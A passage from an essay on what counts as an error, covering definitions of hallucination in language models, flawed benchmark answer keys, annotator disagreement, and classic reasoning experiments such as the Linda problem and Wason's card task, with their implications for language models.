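*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) begins with a model that has just read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone testing summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, but it would count as correct in a test of general knowledge.

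Liu and colleagues therefore want anyone who uses the word "hallucination" to state what they are judging against. They ask for a reference world model, which determines what is true and could be a document, a database or the position on a chessboard; a view, which is the part of that world the model has access to; and a conflict policy, which determines which source takes precedence when two disagree. An output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world under that policy. The answer about Holmes is therefore a hallucination if the reference is the story, but not if it is the real world.

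This would clear up a lot of confusion, and it resembles Kripke's conclusion that a machine malfunctions only when considered as implementing a particular program. But whoever writes the test must still choose the reference, which is hard. For general knowledge, Liu and colleagues suggest a limited reference with a fixed date, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, and accept that the test measures consistency with the reference and not absolute truth. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków the day after the snapshot, "Kraków" would count as a hallucination and "Warsaw" would not. The test writer also decides how to break an answer into claims and how to treat hedges such as "probably".

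Liu and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for a wrong picture of the world, and to treat it as a different failure when a model has learned to sound confident while it is unsure. But their formal definition depends only on the claims in the output. By that definition, the three birthdays DeepSeek gave for Kalai are hallucinations even if the model had no picture of his birthday. Telling the two failures apart would take evidence about the inside of the model, or at least about how its answers vary when someone repeats the question.

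Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, use warrant as the standard instead of truth. They define a hallucination as a model outputting a claim that a suitably idealised person could not have concluded from reliable sources. A model that correctly guesses a stranger's birthday has hallucinated on this definition but not on Liu and colleagues'. Conversely, a model that in 2020 repeated the false assertion behind the 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem would not have hallucinated on this definition, because good sources supported the assertion.

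Both definitions of error seem useful, for different people. A reader who wants to know someone's birthday cares whether the date is true. An editor deciding whether to trust the model with the next hundred birthdays should care more about whether its answer was warranted, because a lucky guess gives no reason to expect the next answer to be right.

### When the answer key is wrong

All these scores depend on an answer key, and people who write keys make mistakes. Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to choose between a true and a false answer for 100 of their questions. The researcher disagreed with the key on 7, though Lin and colleagues suspected that some of these were the researcher's mistakes. A few points either way hardly matter when the best model scores 58 per cent and a person 94, but they matter much more once the leading models are a few points apart.

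Difficult tests are especially likely to have wrong answers in their keys. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and its makers kept only questions that leading models had failed. Suppose that 1,000 questions are submitted, that 20 of them have a wrong key, and that the models can answer 90 per cent of questions correctly. The models fail 98 of the 980 sound questions. They are also marked wrong on nearly all of the 20 faulty ones, because a true answer doesn't match a false key. Keeping only the failed questions therefore raises the share of faulty ones from 2 per cent to about 17 per cent.

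In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, audited the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29 per cent of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer in the key was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, which lasted about a thousandth of a second or less, and theory suggests that in bulk it would not be a gas. The exam's makers reviewed a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated that experts disagreed with the key on about 18 per cent of them. If 18 per cent of the key really were wrong, someone who knew every true answer would score 82 per cent, and a model could score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

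The exam now has a refined edition, HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis describes as an updated set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Refining an answer key is worthwhile, but it requires evidence besides the old key and the models' scores. Dropping every question on which strong models disagreed with the key would also remove the questions that the models got wrong.

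Image datasets have the same problem. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller used a program to find suspicious labels in ten well-known test sets and asked people to check them. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of labels across the ten sets were wrong, and at least 6 per cent in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. On the images with corrected labels, smaller networks sometimes did better than larger ones that had scored higher against the original labels.

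Some of ImageNet's labels have a different problem. The dataset gives each photograph one label, but a photograph of a desk may show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse. It also has separate categories for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". If a network answers "sunglasses" when the label is "sunglass", neither is wrong about the photograph, and the fault lies in allowing only one answer.

### When careful people disagree

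When the people who label examples for a dataset disagree, some of them may have made mistakes, or the question may have no single right answer. Leon Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart in 2024. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, for 500 pairs of sentences, and gave their reasons. Later they judged one another's reasons and their own. The researchers counted a label as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepted any of their own reasons for it, and as a legitimate difference if the annotator still accepted at least one.

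This is a sensible test for slips, and it doesn't need an answer key. But an annotator can stand by a bad reason, as Smith would stand by her answer of 28 for 19 + 19.

More annotators can show whether a disagreement is stable. In 2019 Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski had about 50 people rate each of roughly 500 pairs of sentences. Many of the disagreements persisted as they collected more ratings and gave people more context, and for about a fifth of the pairs the ratings fell into more than one group. For example, some careful readers will think "Tom finished the book" follows from "Tom read the book on the train", because "read the book" suggests reading all of it. Others will think Tom may have read only a chapter. Neither group has overlooked anything, so asking more people would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't resolve it.

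A stable split isn't enough to show that both answers are correct. If half of a panel had heard that Poland had moved its capital to Kraków and half had not, they would split just as steadily, and half of them would be wrong. Whether both answers can be correct depends on how the disagreement could be settled. News reports would settle the question about the capital, and anyone who then changed their answer would admit to having been mistaken. Finding out whether Tom finished his book wouldn't settle whether the first sentence implied that he did. The test's author could add a rule for such sentences, but this would change the question, not show that half the readers had got the old one wrong.

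Scoring models against the majority answer hides this difference. If six readers in ten answer "yes" about Tom's book and four answer "no", a model that answers "no" has erred no more than those four readers. But if the question is how readers would interpret the sentence, the correct answer is the six-to-four split, and a model that predicts 99 per cent of them will answer "yes" is wrong.

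## Whether most people can be wrong about how to reason

Careful readers can disagree about whether Tom finished his book, and neither side has to be mistaken. In each of two famous experiments on reasoning, most people gave the same answer, which the experimenters said was wrong. The experimenters were people too, so they needed a reason to prefer their own answer to the majority's.

### Linda the bank teller

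In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described an invented woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second.

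Probability theory rules that answer out. Every bank teller either is an active feminist or isn't, so

P(teller) = P(teller and feminist) + P(teller and not feminist)

The last term can't be less than zero, so P(teller) can't be less than P(teller and feminist).

Tversky and Kahneman argue that the students judged how much Linda resembled a typical member of each group. The students could reasonably say that she resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller, but they were wrong to use resemblance as a measure of probability. When the experimenters left out the description and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the probabilities correctly.

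An obvious defence of the students is that they took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman tried several versions of the question that should have made this reading less likely, or given people more reason to think carefully.

| Version | People | Favoured "feminist bank teller" |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
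| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate each, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose one to bet on, for a possible $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

The phrase "whether or not" rules out the innocent reading, but more than half of the students still got it wrong. So misreading may explain some of the 85 per cent but not all of it.

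### Four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason invented the other experiment in the 1960s. *Natural and contrived experience in a reasoning problem* (Wason and Shapiro, 1971) describes a version with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, K, 3 and 7. The rule is that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and the task is to say which cards you need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

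The answer is D and 7. A 7 with a D on its back would break the rule. Nothing on the back of the 3 could break it, because the rule allows other letters to have 3s as well. Wason and Shapiro pooled the results of four earlier experiments. Of the 128 students in those experiments, 59 chose D and 3, 42 chose only D, and 5 chose D and 7.

Stich (1985) reports in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* that experimenters uncovered the card a student had asked for and another that the student had ignored. The second card broke the rule. Many students agreed that it did but still insisted that they had needed to see only the first.

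People do better on some versions of the task that don't use letters and numbers. Wason and Shapiro gave 16 students the rule "Every time I go to Manchester I travel by car", with cards showing Manchester, Leeds, car and train. Ten correctly chose Manchester and train, compared with 2 of 16 given letters and numbers. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments. The table uses Wason's cards to represent the corresponding cards in other versions, and gives each choice as a share of the four listed choices only.

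| Cards chosen | Letters and numbers | Everyday rules | Rules about what people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 36% | 23% | 13% |
| D and 3 | 39% | 37% | 19% |
| D, 3 and 7 | 5% | 11% | 4% |
| D and 7 (correct) | 19% | 29% | 64% |

Overall, everyday subject matter helped much less than the Manchester result suggests. People improved greatly when the rule was about what people must do. When the rule is that only people over 19 may drink beer, for example, most people check the beer drinker and the person who is under age. But in that version they look for someone who might be breaking the rule, whereas in Wason's they test whether the rule is true. People may be good at catching under-age drinkers without having a general method for testing "if" statements.

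*50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) presents a later version of the same analysis. On this account, people make the usual choice by intuition, picking cards that match the rule, and the correct choice by deliberation, looking for counterexamples.

### Cohen's argument that the mistakes must be slips

In their experiments, Tversky, Kahneman and Wason judged people's reasoning by what *Reason and Rationality* calls the "Standard Picture", the view that the norms of reasoning come from logic, probability theory and decision theory. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen asked in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) what justifies those norms, and concluded that such experiments could never show people to be irrational.

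As Stich sets it out, the argument starts from our intuitions about particular cases, such as an untaught inclination to judge that one thing follows from another. The simplest set of principles that captures most of these intuitions is both the theory of how people *ought* to reason and the psychologist's theory of their underlying ability to reason. The ability therefore can't be defective, because if it had been different, the intuitions would have been different, and so would the norms. People still make mistakes, but Cohen attributes these to performance, as when a tired speaker who knows the grammar says "the keys to the cabinet is".

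However, the slips can't be random. If everyone had the right rule about Linda but sometimes failed to apply it and guessed, at most half of them would choose the wrong statement, and 85 per cent did. Cohen could fairly reply that the slip about the keys isn't random either, but we would then need some evidence that people have the rule.

Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 doctors to rank symptoms by how likely a patient with a given illness was to have them. On average, 91 per cent ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a likely one above the unlikely symptom alone. For example, they thought that a woman with a blood clot in the lung was more likely to have both shortness of breath and partial paralysis than to have partial paralysis. When the experimenters discussed such answers with another 24 doctors, none defended them, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

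Tversky and Kahneman call a judgement a fallacy only if most people who make it would accept, after an explanation, that they made a real error and should have known better. This makes a fallacy a mistake by the person's own standard, which is closer to Cohen's view than the dispute suggests. Unlike them, though, Cohen would call the doctors' mistake a slip.

But people don't always favour the textbook answer on reflection. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students two arguments about Linda. One was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the other was that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. The second convinced 65 per cent of them. Under Cohen's method, these judgements would have to count as data too.

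Stich objects that reasoning abilities may vary from person to person, as dialects do, in which case Cohen's method produces many sets of norms. We could say that each person's set is right for that person, but Stich thinks that if someone's stupid inference fits their underlying ability, we should conclude that the ability is stupid too. He also rejects the majority's reasoning as the standard. For example, a pupil who comes top in one test will probably do somewhat worse in the next, because coming top usually takes some luck. Stich thinks it very likely that most people ignore this effect, and says that if they do, they infer badly.

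Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett had argued in 1980 that people can also endorse a bad rule after thinking about it. Many gamblers believe that a six is "due" after a long run without one, and Henry Coppée's nineteenth-century textbook *Elements of Logic* taught this belief. The chance of at least one six in eleven throws is about 87 per cent, but after ten throws without a six, the chance on the eleventh is still one in six.

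Stich proposes that we judge people's reasoning by the principles that experts accept on reflection. Many of us do this when a statistician contradicts us. But Coppée's students presumably considered him an expert, and he was wrong because of how dice behave. Anyone who bets heavily on overdue sixes will lose money in the long run, whatever the experts think. Likewise, if two tickets cost the same and one pays if Linda is a bank teller while the other pays only if she is a feminist bank teller, the second can never pay when the first doesn't. As Cohen could point out, we need intuitions to draw conclusions from how dice behave, but they needn't be the same intuitions we are testing.

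### What abler people answer

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West looked for slips in a different way, by giving the same people many reasoning tasks. If the mistakes were momentary lapses, people who made one with the cards would be no more likely than others to make one on another task. In two studies published in 1998, Stanovich and West found correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.4 between scores on several tasks, including the cards with letters and numbers. (A correlation of 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly.) People who did well on university admission tests were also more likely to give the textbook answer about Linda and about the cards.

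This is good evidence against momentary lapses, but weaker evidence against a lasting limit, such as a small working memory, which Cohen might also count as a matter of performance.

The case for the textbook answer about Linda is the two-line proof, which would be just as good if the ablest students had all got the question wrong. Abler people might see something that others miss, but their agreement with the textbook is not a reliable sign that it is right. Admission tests and the Linda question both reward the habit of setting aside what you know and attending only to the form of a question, and the same schools prepare students for both. Able people can also accept a mistake, as the specialists who accepted the faulty 1986 proof did, though they were much abler at group theory than the people who had no opinion on it.

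### Answering a different question

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist, has argued since the early 1990s that the mistake about Linda may not be a mistake. On one view, probability is the frequency of something in a long series of cases. A single woman has no frequency of being a bank teller, so on this view the students broke no law of probability. Gigerenzer also points out that "probable" has several meanings in ordinary English, including "plausible", and a feminist bank teller does make a more plausible story. When he and Ralph Hertwig asked people to put the question in their own words, most didn't use a mathematical sense of "probable".

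He adds that people do much better when asked about numbers of cases, an effect that Tversky and Kahneman had reported themselves. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. The second estimate was higher for 65 per cent of the students. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, the share giving a higher second estimate fell to 25 per cent, and to 11 per cent among students who had also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

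These results show that people can use the rule when the wording brings it to mind. They don't show that everyone who got Linda wrong had understood a different question. Tversky and Kahneman also ran a test that used neither "probable" nor "and". An experimenter would roll a die with four green and two red faces 20 times, and a student would win $25 if a chosen sequence came up. Two of the sequences on offer were

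1. red, green, red, red, red
2. green, red, green, red, red, red

The second sequence contains the first, so it wins only when the first does too. But its higher share of green makes it more like the die, and 65 per cent of the 125 students who played for real money chose it. It is hard to see what other question they could have been answering correctly.

The error about Linda is less persistent than it first seemed, though. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found significantly fewer violations than Tversky and Kahneman when people had a mild incentive to answer correctly, and far fewer when they could consult each other, especially in groups of three. If the groups had adopted the most common answer from the original experiment, violations would have risen. Presumably someone in the group often pointed out that feminist bank tellers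 are bank tellers, and the others accepted the argument.

The defence that people are answering a different question works better for the cards. In 1994, Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed that people treat the four cards as a sample and ask which would be most informative about a rule for a much larger pack. Suppose one card in ten in the pack has a D and one in five has a 3. A card showing a 3 will have a D on its back half the time if the rule holds, but only a tenth of the time if letters and numbers are unrelated. A card showing a 7 will never have a D on its back if the rule holds, and will have one a tenth of the time if they are unrelated, so in both cases the back will usually show another letter. If the two possibilities are equally likely to begin with, turning the 3 gives on average nearly three times as much information as turning the 7.

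By this standard, choosing D and 3 is sensible. Wason and Shapiro had already suspected that some of their students were thinking of a larger pack. But they had told the students that the rule applied only to the four cards, for which turning over the 3 is useless. Perhaps the students misunderstood the instructions but reasoned well about the larger pack they had in mind.

### When a wrong answer is the best use of effort

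One can also accept that an answer is wrong but deny that the person reasoned badly. Thinking takes time and effort, and according to the "resource-rational" accounts that Falk Lieder, Tom Griffiths and others have developed, the best method for a limited mind is the one that best balances accuracy against that time and effort. This method may still produce regular errors.

One of their examples is that people's guesses stay too close to the number they start from. Suppose someone who doesn't know when George Washington became president starts from 1776, the year of American independence, and moves the guess later one year at a time. The true date is 1789. Let the penalty be the square of the error in years, plus 6 for each step of thinking. The first step reduces the penalty for error from 13² to 12², a difference of 25, so it is worth taking. With four years to go, another step reduces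 it by 16 − 9 = 7, which is just enough to be worthwhile. With three to go, the reduction is 9 − 4 = 5, which isn't enough. The best plan therefore stops at 1786, and people who follow it will guess too early every time. In reality, nobody guessing a date knows how many years are left, and Lieder and Griffiths' models allow for this.

The answer 1786 is then wrong, even though it was not an error to stop thinking there. Similarly, a language model can be right to answer when it is 80 per cent sure and still turn out to be wrong. We still need the ordinary standard, which compares the answer with the true date, because without that date we couldn't say what more thinking would have gained.

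The weakness of such accounts is that the penalty for each step is easy to adjust. With a penalty of 8, the best plan would stop at 1785, and almost any bias can look sensible under some penalty. So the penalty needs to be measured separately, for example by testing how answers change when people have less time. Such accounts also fit some biases better than others. Judging by resemblance is quick and often gives the right order of probabilities, so it may be a good general method. But Tversky and Kahneman found in interviews that students generally had noticed that one statement about Linda included the other. The students didn't see that this settled the question, though seeing it would have taken little more effort.

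### Whether psychologists need a standard at all

In *Subtracting “ought” from “is”* (2011), Elqayam and Evans proposed that psychologists should stop evaluating how well people reason. They distinguish the claim that people's thinking reflects a formal system, such as logic or probability theory, from the claim that people's thinking ought to conform to that system. Evidence bears on the first claim, but Elqayam and Evans think it can't decide between rival versions of the second.

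In the card task, the correct choice is D and 7 by logic, but D and 3 by Oaksford and Chater's calculation. Counting people's choices may show which standard they come closer to, but not which they should have followed. Elqayam and Evans accuse both Oaksford and Chater, who rely on the most common answer, and Stanovich and West, who relied on the answers of the most able people, of inferring how people ought to reason from how they do reason. They also think that the habit of grading people's reasoning has distorted research, for example by making psychologists concentrate on untrained people and unfamiliar puzzles. They would rather follow linguists, who describe what speakers know without telling them how to speak.

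Elqayam and Evans accept statements about what people ought to do to reach a goal, such as telling a driver "You must take the second exit". They object to "ought" when it expresses a judgement that doesn't depend on anyone's goals, as in "Poverty should not exist".

Critics replied that some puzzles have only one answer that anyone defends, and that people sometimes need correcting, as problem gamblers do. Elqayam and Evans can accept the second point, because a gambler who wants to win money and bets on a six because he thinks it is overdue is failing by his own goal. But by that standard, many of the answers previously marked wrong are still errors. For example, the students who bet on the longer sequence of colours wanted the $25 but chose the sequence with the smaller chance of winning it.

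Elqayam and Evans seem right that explaining how people reason doesn't require a norm. A theory of why people turn over the 3 needs to predict that they will, and it predicts this equally well whether or not we call the choice a mistake. But anyone who wants to teach statistics to doctors also needs a standard of correct reasoning. The argument continued in *From Is to Ought* (Elqayam and Over, 2016), a collection of 24 articles by 55 authors, with sections for and against the use of norms.

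### Language models with human biases

People's judgement of an argument also depends on whether they believe its conclusion. "All fish can fly, and salmon are fish, so salmon can fly" is a valid argument, because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were. "All trees need light, and oaks need light, so oaks are trees" is invalid, because the same reasoning would show that grass is a tree. In 1983 Jonathan Evans and two colleagues found that people accepted 71 per cent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 56 per cent of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

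Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that several language models, much like people, judged arguments like these more accurately when valid arguments had true conclusions and invalid ones had false conclusions. The models also did better on Wason's task with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. That year, Tiwalayo Eisape and colleagues found that larger models reasoned more logically than smaller ones, and sometimes more logically than people, but still made some of the same mistakes as people.

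Also in 2024, Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi gave seven language models a set of classic puzzles and found that the models' wrong answers often differed from the ones people usually give. The puzzles are now of little use for testing the strongest models, which can write long computer-checked proofs and were trained on text that contains the Linda problem many times.

Whether a model errs when it repeats a human mistake depends on what the model is meant to do. In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model trained further on more than 10 million choices by people in 160 psychological experiments. It was trained to predict what each person chose, whether or not the choice was right. If a student in such an experiment turned over D and 3, the correct prediction was "D and 3", and a model that predicted D and 7 would have a higher loss.

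Suppose a hospital uses one model to predict what its doctors will conclude and another to advise them. Both rank shortness of breath together with partial paralysis as more likely than partial paralysis. If the hospital's doctors are like those Tversky and Kahneman tested, the first model is right about roughly nine in ten of them. The second has given them bad advice, which they are unlikely to notice because most of them would have made the same mistake. A single model could do both jobs if the hospital specified whether it was asking what the doctors would say or which is more likely.
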